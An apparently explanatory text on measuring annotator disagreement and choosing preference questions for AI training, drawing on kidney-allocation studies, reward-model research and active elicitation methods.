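Suppose annotators split evenly between the religious and secular replies to the grieving user. Every annotator may be torn, and equally likely to choose either reply each time. Or half may always choose the religious reply and half the secular one. Or nobody may have a preference, and annotators pick at random because the form requires a choice.

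Saravanan and colleagues use three quantities to describe these possibilities. On each occasion, a person prefers A (scored +1), prefers B (−1) or has no preference (0). One person's average score over many occasions is m.

- Average preference, μ, is the average of m across people.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across people. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency and 1 if two equal camps never waver.
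- The no-preference share, α, is how often people have no preference, averaged across everyone.

| | Everyone is torn | Two firm camps | Nobody has a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| τ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| α | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose A when forced | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give the same forced answer twice | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Choose "no preference" if offered | 0% | 0% | 100% |

### What one forced answer leaves open

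With one forced answer per person, the only thing a researcher can learn is the share of people who choose A. If people without a preference pick each side half the time, that share is (1 + μ)/2, so it determines μ. It puts only loose limits on the other two quantities:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For a six-to-four split, μ is 0.2, and the no-preference share could be anything from 0 to 80%. At 80%, the other 20% of people always prefer A and those with no preference choose at random between A and B, which gives A 60% of the answers. If everyone has a preference, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

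More annotators don't help. Suppose one of these situations calls for averaging the answers and another calls for serving two groups separately. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any procedure based on single forced answers will choose wrongly at least half the time in at least one of the two. A better reward model doesn't help either, because *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that comparisons encode only the probability of preferring one option to another, however that probability arose.

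### Asking the same person twice

If we score a forced choice of A as +1 and a forced choice of B as −1, the product of two answers is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The chance that they differ is therefore (1 − the average product) / 2.

Two different people answer independently, so their average product is μ × μ. For one person answering twice, it is m². Averaged over everyone, m² equals μ² + τ, because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Therefore:

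disagreement between people = (1 − μ²) / 2

disagreement with oneself = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves τ/2, so persistent disagreement is twice the gap between how often two people give different answers and how often one person gives a different answer when asked again.

If 60% of people always choose the religious reply and 40% always choose the secular one, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time and nobody changes their answer when asked again, so τ is 0.96. If everyone instead chooses the religious reply 60% of the time, two people still disagree 48% of the time, but one person's repeated answers also differ 48% of the time, so τ is 0.

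τ does not count how many people hold firm views. It is 0.30 in the balanced two-answer versions of both Converse's account (30% firm, 70% guessing) and Achen's, so two answers per person can't separate them.

### Adding a "no preference" option

If people can answer "no preference", α is the share who do, and μ is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. Offering this option distinguishes a population of torn people from one in which nobody has a preference, which repeated forced choices cannot do. But it can't distinguish torn people from two equal camps with firm preferences, because in both cases the answers split evenly between A and B and nobody chooses "no preference". Identifying all three quantities requires both repeated questions and a "no preference" option.

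A "no preference" option could also help distinguish Converse's account from Achen's. If Converse's guessers admitted that they had no preference, α would be 70%, while in Achen's account it would be 0. But getting people to admit this is difficult, since Converse's unstable answers came from people who had already said they had an opinion.

Saravanan and colleagues extend the design by offering separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare", which measure each kind of undecided answer, whereas a single button measures only the total. They also ask people twice with the option to abstain, which shows whether the same people abstain each time and whether those who abstain often tend to lean towards A or B when they do choose.

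### Persistent disagreement about a kidney

Boerstler and colleagues did not calculate τ, but they published enough detail about the repeated kidney choices in their study to estimate it. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one elderly dependant, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. A received 63.2% of the choices, and response stability averaged 85.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points between people.

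Two different people would disagree 2 × 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.465 of the time. A person with stability s gives two different answers to the same question 2s(1 − s) of the time. Averaging this over people requires the mean of s², which is the square of the mean stability plus the square of its standard deviation, or 0.858² + 0.141² = 0.756. On average, then, people disagree with themselves 2 × (0.858 − 0.756), or about 0.204, of the time.

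Persistent disagreement is twice the gap, 2 × (0.465 − 0.204), or about 0.52. The total variance of the answers is 1 − μ², which is 0.93 here, so persistent disagreement accounts for 56% of it. The same calculation works for other pairs in the study:

| Pair | Chose A | Stability (standard deviation) | Differ from others | Differ from themselves | τ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
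| The pair above | 63.2% | 85.8% (14.1) | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 56% |
| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% (14.4) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 61% |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% (14.5) | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 58% |
| An uncontroversial pair | 99.2% | 99.0% (3.8) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | about 0% |

On the controversial pairs, somewhat more than half of the variation comes from differences between people's usual answers, and the rest comes from people departing from their own usual answer.

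These estimates are approximate. Each person saw a pair at most 20 times, which slightly inflates the stability figures. Correcting for this would lower the first τ from 0.52 to about 0.50 if everyone saw the pair 20 times, or 0.48 if they saw it ten times. The 63.2% may also give extra weight to people who completed more sessions. The largest source of uncertainty is the sample of only 52 participants, which gives τ a margin of error of roughly 0.15. The calculation also assumes that each person's answers were independent.

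The study forced people to choose a patient, so its data can't determine α. With μ at 0.26 and τ at 0.52, the limits given earlier allow α to be anywhere from 0 to 41%. The inconsistent answers could all come from people who preferred different patients on different days, or mostly from people who had no preference and had to pick someone.

### Do undecided people toss a fair coin?

The result for single forced answers assumes that people without a preference pick either side with equal probability. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Indecision Modeling* by giving two groups 15 kidney allocation choices and letting only one group answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

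| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could choose the coin (62 people) | 581 answers (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |
| Had to choose a patient (60 people) | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | not offered |

If each coin answer counts as half a vote for each patient, the more popular patient gets 77% of the votes in the group with the coin option and 83% in the group that had to choose. McElfresh and colleagues found the difference significant (p < 0.01). Their test treated every answer as independent, although each person gave 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

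Judging from the figures, people who would have chosen the coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose a patient. Many of them probably leaned one way. McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons for declining to choose besides indifference, such as seeing strong points on both sides, finding neither option good enough, or not wanting to "play god".

Saravanan and colleagues show that single forced answers no longer identify even μ if annotators with no preference favour one reply by an unknown amount. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer reply A, 30% prefer reply B, and 40% have no preference but choose the reply on the left three times out of four. If A is always on the left, 60% of annotators choose it, even though the average preference is zero. Randomising the order would correct for this bias, but not for a habit of choosing the longer reply.

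Language models are a poor substitute for people when estimating α. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, several models could choose a coin flip when deciding who should receive a kidney, but they rarely did. Training them on a small set of human decisions made them express more indecision, but their use of the coin flip still did not fully match people's.

### Denoise, personalise or ask further

Saravanan and colleagues use their three quantities in a rule for handling disagreement on a query. The developer sets separate thresholds for α and τ.

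| Estimates | Action | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| α above its threshold | Ask further | Collect richer answers, or don't commit to either option yet |
| α below, τ above | Personalise | Preserve the differences between people |
| Both below | Denoise | Treat the variation as random and use the average |

The rule checks α first because Saravanan and colleagues consider it more cautious to learn why people are undecided before averaging or personalising. For the kidney pair, τ is far above the 0.15 threshold they use in their simulations, but α could be on either side of it. The data therefore rule out denoising but don't show whether to personalise or ask further.

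The rule is a sensible starting point, but it can lead to the wrong action. If everyone is truly indifferent, α is 100% and the developer would ask further, although either reply would do. The developer would also ask further if 80% of people were firmly split between the two replies and 20% had no preference, even though the developer could already serve the 80%. With a τ threshold of 0.15, the developer would average the answers and overlook a firm minority of 3%, because τ is only 4 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.12. That may be acceptable when the question is about formatting, but not when it is about whether a reply is dangerous.

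It also misses people who are still working out what they think. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some participants who kept weighing many characteristics had not yet formed their preferences, in which case researchers should keep presenting them with cases. If these people always picked a patient instead of choosing "no preference", they would not raise α. Researchers following the rule could then denoise their inconsistent answers when it would be better to ask them about more cases.

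Even when personalising is the right action, estimating τ from repeated answers shows only that people differ, not which groups exist or what each wants. Richer questions can help developers find that out. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that comparisons of two options are not always enough to separate groups with different preferences and that developers need richer feedback.

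### How many repeats does the rule need?

Saravanan and colleagues tested the rule on 360 simulated queries, divided equally between the three actions.

| Correct action | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personalise | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Ask further | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Both thresholds were 0.15. Each query had 512 single forced answers, between 2 and 64 pairs of repeated answers, and an equal number of answers with an abstention option. All three groups of queries had the same values of μ, so a rule that used only the single answers could do no better than chance. A rule that used only repeats confused queries that needed further questions with those that needed denoising, while one that used only abstention confused queries that needed denoising with those that needed personalisation. Only a rule that used both reliably recovered all three actions.

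"Reliably" still allows many mistakes on individual queries. With 64 repeat pairs, the standard error of the estimated τ is about 0.12. The queries to denoise have a τ only 0.13 below the threshold, so about one in seven of them would get an estimate above it and be misclassified.

The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee, which requires far more data. The margin Γ is the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold, here 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. For Q queries and a permitted failure probability δ, this many repeat pairs per query are enough:

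repeat pairs = (32 / Γ²) × ln(6Q / δ)

For one query at 95% confidence, this requires (32 / 0.0169) × ln(120), or about 9,000, repeat pairs. The guarantee also requires about 36,000 single answers and 570 answers with an abstention option. Getting all 360 queries right at once would take about 20,000 repeat pairs per query.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses bounds that hold for any distribution of answers, and it allows for errors in several estimates separately. A normal approximation suggests that about 200 repeat pairs would be enough for one query at the same margin. Even that would require 200 people to answer the same question twice, and most preference datasets have fewer than ten annotators per query.

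Pooling queries is the obvious solution, although the paper doesn't analyse it. With one repeat pair on each of 2,000 queries, the repeats would contribute a standard error of only about 0.02 to the average τ. The error would be larger if a few people supplied most of the repeats.

When pooling, a researcher who estimates μ from n single answers and then squares the estimate gets a result that is too high on average by (1 − μ²)/n, which makes the estimate of τ too low by the same amount. This hardly matters with 512 answers, but with four it can lower the estimate of τ by as much as 0.25. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction. Counting disagreements between pairs of different people also avoids the problem.

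The text-labelling experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, described earlier, shows how this could work. Its workers disagreed with one another on 33.3% of labels and with their own earlier labels on 25.8%. The 7.5-point gap gives an average τ of about 0.15, or 22% of the variance, compared with 56% to 61% for the controversial kidney pairs. This calculation treats all four tasks as having two labels, though two had three. Much more of the disagreement about the texts than about the kidney pairs therefore came from people changing their own answers.

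However, an average τ of 0.15 can't guide decisions about individual queries, because it could mean that every query has a τ of 0.15 or that 15% of them divide people into firm, equal camps while the rest produce only noise. A developer could pool queries that seem alike, such as those on the same topic with similar splits, but this is risky because similar splits can have different causes, as Gordon and colleagues' estimates of flip probability show. A statistical model that gives each query its own τ, but uses similar queries to steady the estimate, would be a reasonable compromise.

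### Memory, changed minds and stable misreadings

All of the paper's tests use synthetic data, which Saravanan and colleagues generated from the constructions in their proofs. The tests confirm that the estimates behave as predicted when the assumptions are true, but they can't show whether real annotators satisfy those assumptions.

The estimate of τ assumes that a person's two answers are independent, apart from that person's lasting tendency. If people remember and repeat their first answer, the estimate is too high. For example, if everyone is torn but copies their first answer from memory 40% of the time, disagreement with oneself falls from 50% to 30%, and the estimated τ rises from 0 to 0.40. Following the rule would then mean personalising to pure noise. In the kidney example, if people copied their first answer from memory in a fifth of repeated pairs, the true τ would be about 0.42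 instead of 0.52, although the shuffled presentation makes such copying less likely.

Changes of mind usually have the opposite effect. Suppose two equal camps hold firm views, and one person in ten on each side permanently switches sides before the second asking. Everyone has a settled view on both occasions, but 10% of people contradict their first answer, and τ falls from 1 to 0.80 because the calculation counts these changes as noise.

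Waiting longer before repeating a question reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds. Comparing several intervals would help separate these effects. If τ falls quickly over the first few days and then levels off, fading memory is a plausible explanation, while a steady decline over months would point to changing views. Asking a third time, as in Heise's method for opinion surveys, can also help separate lasting change from random error.

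Stable misreadings are harder to detect. In the earlier example of the database server, annotators who understood the request differently could each repeat their answers perfectly, and τ would be high even if they had identical values. Personalising would be a mistake in that case, because the developer should find out what the user meant. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ includes lasting differences in how people interpret the task or apply the criteria.

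A researcher could measure this by collecting repeated answers both before and after clarifying the request. If τ falls from 0.50 to 0.20, differences in interpretation probably caused much of the original disagreement. Malaviya and colleagues' experiment with added context was similar, but its annotators did not repeat their answers, so we can't tell whether the context reduced persistent disagreement or only noise.

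How often people choose "no preference" depends on how the question offers it, as the survey experiments on "don't know" found. If choosing it is quicker than reading two long replies, it will also attract people who have a preference but don't want to do the work. A developer could require the same short explanation for every answer, including "no preference", so that abstaining saves no effort.

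### Separating the average score from its spread

The reward models described earlier that predict a range of scores have a related identification problem. If each reply has an average score r and a standard deviation s, the chance of choosing reply 1 over reply 2 is:

P(1 over 2) = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under a bell curve. Fang and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spreads, because doubling every r and s leaves the fraction in the formula unchanged. Comparisons can't determine the level of the scores either, because adding a constant to every r also leaves it unchanged.

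Their remedy, asking whether each reply passes a low threshold t₁ and a higher one t₂, fixes both. If shares q₁ and q₂ of these judgements, called anchor labels, pass the thresholds, let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding numbers of standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(q₁) and Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then:

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = t₁ + s × z₁

The thresholds need to be well placed. Suppose they are at 0 and 1. If 99% of judgements pass the low threshold and 98% pass the high one, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.7. If 97% pass the high one instead, it gives 2.2. A change of one percentage point alters the estimated spread by about 40%, so estimating it from thresholds that nearly every reply passes would take a very large number of judgements.

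Fang and colleagues trained models with and without anchors on several datasets. A model trained on MultiPref with spreads but no anchors scored 73.2% on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better reply. Adding anchor labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the score to 80.4%. On PPE-P, another test, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

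The improvement on RewardBench may come from extra information in the anchor labels rather than from solving the identification problem. The labels include a strong language model's judgement of each reply's quality, which the models without anchors in the main comparison did not receive. A fairer test would give the same labels to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, for example by training it to predict them as a second task. If that model improved just as much, the gain would come from the extra judgements rather than a better estimate of the spread.

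## Choosing which questions to ask when answers are unreliable

People will answer only so many questions, so in active preference elicitation, a computer chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. The computer starts with many hypotheses about what the person values, such as possible weights for each characteristic of a kidney patient. It asks the question whose answer should narrow these hypotheses most, updates them, and repeats.

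### Why an unpredictable answer can be worthless

Choosing the question whose answer is hardest to predict can lead to questions that people can't answer reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If the user's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, asking "4.9 or 5.1?" splits the possibilities in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. The paper also proves that under volume removal, a popular version of this approach, a choice between two identical options counts as the best possible question.

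The rule increasingly selects close calls as the system learns. At first, the system can't predict many answers because it has little information about the person. Once its weights are roughly right, the answers it still can't predict are mostly choices between options that the person values almost equally. The kidney participants contradicted themselves most on these choices.

Expected information gain corrects for this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew the person's preferences:

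information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the preferences were known

A bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the chance of answer A is p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Suppose two hypotheses about a person are equally likely. The table compares a question on which the hypotheses make different predictions with one that is a close call under both.

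| Question | Chance of A under hypothesis 1 | Chance of A under hypothesis 2 | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if preferences were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses differ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Close call under both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hypotheses differ, but 20% of answers flip at random | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1 bit | 0.83 | 0.17 |

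All three answers are equally unpredictable, but the system learns nothing from the close call. Random flips lower the 0.90 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which removes about two thirds of the question's value. A system that ignores the flips will also become overconfident. After one answer of "A", it will give hypothesis 1 a probability of 90% instead of the correct 74%.

How well information gain selects questions depends on the assumed model of how people answer. If the model assumes that people always choose the option they value more, the subtracted term is zero for every question, and the rule again selects the question with the least predictable answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, close calls score low. If a speed loses one point of value for each metre per second it is from the user's ideal, "4.9 or 5.1?" is worth about 0.007 bits and "0 or 10?" about 0.76 bits. Both questions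 test whether the ideal is above or below 5, but people can answer the second one reliably.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules, information gain and volume removal, with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in mixed order. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the system had learned from those questions. The study did not test random questions, so it shows only that information gain did better than volume removal.

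### Simulated people with unstable preferences

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compares active and random questioning when answers are unreliable. The researchers simulated people who scored each option by adding up 3 to 15 weighted features. After 5 to 50 questions, the system estimated the weights and predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new pairs. One active method chose the pair whose options scored most equally under its current weights, which is close to the least-predictable rule. The other used information gain. Both methods beat random questions when the simulated people answered with perfect consistency.

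| Problem | How the simulation represented it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response noise | A random amount added to the difference between the two scores | Information gain beat random questions even with the most noise; the other active method did so only with little noise |
| Preference noise | New weights for every question, varying around a fixed average | Active methods did about as well as random questions unless the noise was small |
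| Preference change | One change of weights, after 10, 20 or 30 questions | Information gain usually recovered with 5 features; with 10 features and a later change, both active methods were often no better than random questions, and sometimes worse |
| Wrong decision rule | People used if-then rules, combinations of features, or features hidden from the system | Little or no advantage when the mismatch was large |

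Response noise mostly affects close calls, so a system can reduce its effect by asking about options that differ more. Preference noise is harder to avoid because it grows with the differences between the options. But the simulations also made preference noise larger, so some of the contrast between the two kinds comes from the amount of noise. With the noise parameter σ set to 2 for both, a rough calculation for ten features suggests that response noise reverses about 8% of answers to random pairs and preference noise reverses about 26%.

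Active questioning was slow to recover when preferences changed because it had chosen its questions using answers that were now out of date. Both active methods recovered well from a smaller change, in which simulated people went from using every feature to using only their four most important ones, but did worst when people gave the features entirely new weights. Counting recent answers more heavily, the remedy mentioned earlier, requires some idea of whether and when preferences are changing.

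When the system assumes the wrong decision rule, more questions help only up to a point. If someone follows if-then rules but the system fits weights, even the best weights will mispredict some choices. With if-then rules and many features, choosing questions by information gain worked only marginally better than choosing them at random after 30 comparisons. With few features, both active methods did about as well as random choice or worse.

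### What studies with people have found

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested actively chosen questions on 193 online workers in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. Each person compared policies for allocating hospital beds to COVID-19 patients, in ten actively chosen pairs and ten random ones. The system then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the person chose between the two recommendations. Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 (61%) chose the recommendation based on the actively chosen pairs.

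This is good evidence that actively choosing questions can help real people, at least within one short session. The method allowed for inconsistent answers and chose questions to improve the final recommendation rather than to learn every weight precisely. The 61% may understate its advantage, because people's final choices were also noisy. If 20% of those choices were randomly flipped, the underlying figure would be 68%.

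Tests published since the simulations have not resolved the main concern they raised. In *Active Inference with People* (2026), 200 people each answered about ten adaptively chosen questions, which yielded more information than the same number of random ones. However, the questions varied in difficulty, as in a test, and did not ask for preferences. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a simulated robot to carry coffee. The robot learned better when its questions targeted a feature that earlier teaching had left unclear, and better still when it also told people which feature to focus on. But the researchers had told participants what the robot should do, so the participants' own preferences could not change.

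The larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues chose its non-repeated pairs at random, so it did not test active questioning either. Because each participant answered well over a hundred random pairs, researchers could still run that test on the existing data. They could let an active method choose some of those pairs and see whether it predicts the remaining answers better than a random selection does.

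Results for chatbot training conflict. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that one active method did little better than random selection for models with up to 7 billion parameters, and took about 20 times as long per round. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one sixth of the data by favouring pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used replies from 30 models, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared replies from the single model being trained, which probably left less to gain from careful selection. Both studies used AI judges to supply the preferences, so neither shows how well active selection works when people answer inconsistently.

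### A new item, a repeat, another person or a reason

| Next question | What it can reveal | When it adds little |
|---|---|---|
| A new item for the same person | How the person decides in general | The decision concerns one particular item |
| The same item for the same person | The person's usual answer, and how noisy their answers are | The person remembers the first answer or misreads the question again |
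| The same item for someone else | How views vary across people | The system serves only the first person |
| A request for reasons | Misreadings, missing considerations, or a wrong model | The person can't explain the choice accurately |

Research on labels with right answers suggests, as a rule of thumb, that repeating labels is more useful when annotators make more mistakes. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many items once if workers are accurate enough. In simulations for *ActiveLab* (2023), repeating labels appeared vital when more than 20% were wrong. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats asking one expert again as equivalent to asking several annotators.

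That equivalence does not hold for preferences. Asking a believer three times about the replies to the grieving user shows what that believer wants, while asking three people gives some idea of what users in general want. Asking more people is therefore a better way to estimate an average preference than repeating the question. For the controversial kidney pair, whose persistent disagreement was about 0.52, asking 100 people twice takes 200 answers but is only as precise as asking 128 people once. Repeats are still needed to separate persistent disagreement from noise.

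A new item usually reveals more about one person's general rule than an exact repeat does. In the earlier example with 20% flips, a second answer adds about 0.13 bits whether the system repeats the question or asks a new one that separates the hypotheses equally well. But if the person remembers the first answer or misreads the question the same way, the repeat adds no information. A few repeats are still useful because they help estimate how noisy the answers are, and calculating information gain depends on a realistic estimate of that noise.

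Asking participants for their reasons is most useful when the model keeps making wrong predictions. For example, a participant in a kidney study might treat long working hours as a sign of good health. One explanation could reveal this directly, which no number of comparisons would do. Explanations are less useful for predicting whether an answer will change, as Zaller and Feldman found with remarks from a single interview.

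### When a repeat is worth its cost

*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) considers three items that need a yes-or-no label. The first has two "yes" answers, the second has one "yes" and one "no", and the third has a single "yes". If every level of support is equally likely beforehand, one more answer raises the chance of labeling the second item correctly from 50% to 69%. It doesn't raise that chance for the other two, because a "no" would not overturn two "yes" answers and would only tie with one.

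If someone gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time, acting on one answer is wrong 20% of the time. Asking the same person again once does not reduce that error. If the answers match, the decision stays the same, and if they conflict, the system has to guess. The repeat helps only if the system responds to a conflict with something other than guessing, such as asking a third time or using a cautious default.

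The table is for a system that asks the question twice, and a third time if the first two answers conflict. The last column shows how many times worse a wrong decision must be than asking one question for the repetition to be worthwhile.

| Chance that an answer departs from the usual one | Wrong after one answer | Wrong after repeats | Average extra questions | Break-even cost of a wrong decision |
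|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 1.10 | 26 times |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 1.32 | 14 times |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 1.48 | 31 times |

Repeating a question helps soonest when answers are moderately unreliable, because very reliable answers leave little to correct and very unreliable ones need many more repeats. A person who departs from their usual answer 40% of the time may also barely care which option they get, so a mistake about their preference may matter little. But if the question is whether a reply could injure someone, a mistake can do serious harm however weak the annotator's preference.

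Bıyık and colleagues' system stops asking when a question would provide too little information to justify the burden of asking it, but the same amount of information is more useful on some subjects than others. *VISTA* (2026) therefore chooses questions by how much they reveal about the answers it will later need to predict. It stops when the best remaining question's value falls below a set fraction of the first question's. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) also accounts for how likely people are to respond.

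### Rare situations and hard questions

A system that chooses questions to predict everyday choices will seldom ask about rare situations, even though mistakes in them may do the most harm. Designers can weight situations by their stakes as well as their frequency, so that one arising in 1 in 10,000 conversations counts as much as one arising in every conversation if a mistake in it does 10,000 times the harm. But they then depend on answers about cases that few people have considered.

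The food survey by Rigby and colleagues suggests that difficulty, rather than novelty, makes answers unreliable. If so, this dilemma is less severe, because a system could ask easy questions about unfamiliar situations, such as choices between options that differ greatly, and use the answers to predict harder cases.

Those predictions depend on the model. Suppose someone considers a patient's waiting time only when both patients would gain about the same number of years. Their answers to easy questions, where the gap in years gained is large, would suggest that waiting time doesn't matter to them. The system would have to ask about closer cases to find out that it does.

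Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the informative questions if the goal is to predict the preferred option in every pair. The system can already predict which option wins when the difference is large, so the room for improvement is in the near-ties. The reasoning is sound, but settling a near-tie directly takes many answers. If someone picks the preferred option 90% of the time, a majority of three independent answers identifies it with more than 95% confidence. At 55%, this would take about 270 answers. Zhao and Jun's method needs fewer because it also learns from other pairs, but it assumes that its model of preferences is correct.

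A reasonable compromise is to begin with easy questions and then use a few hard ones to test the model. If it fails on the hard ones, asking for reasons may reveal why. If answers about a high-stakes case remain close to 50–50, a cautious default is safer than treating a slight majority as a settled preference.

### Easier questions or more thought?

Demanding questions can change how people answer. According to *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country*, questions designed for statistical efficiency made respondents more likely to use shortcuts, especially if they could not read. These questions still gave more information when the researchers' initial guesses about preferences were good, but a traditional design did better when the guesses were poor. This supports asking easy questions at the start, when a system has the least information about people's preferences.

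Making questions easier can also remove information about how people weigh features against each other. Merker and colleagues' participants reported less effort when told which feature to focus on, but one participant was unsure how much to prioritize it over the others. In simulations with one unclear feature, this kind of guidance helped at first and then made the results worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the rest.

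Thinking more before answering should help with slips, misreadings and unformed preferences, but it may not settle real conflicts like the harder kidney choices. The annotators for *VariErr NLI* agreed more after reviewing their own labels, and practice made choices more consistent in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment with noises.

Asking people questions does not necessarily make them think harder about the outcome. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant. When the assistant asked clarifying questions, people felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking its responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke requirements they had stated.

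To test deliberation directly, researchers could randomly assign some people to receive background information and a day to think before answering about an unfamiliar case. Everyone would answer again weeks later, with the case reworded so that they couldn't repeat a remembered answer. If the people who deliberated were more consistent, the researchers could compare that benefit with the benefit of spending the same time and money on extra questions or extra people.
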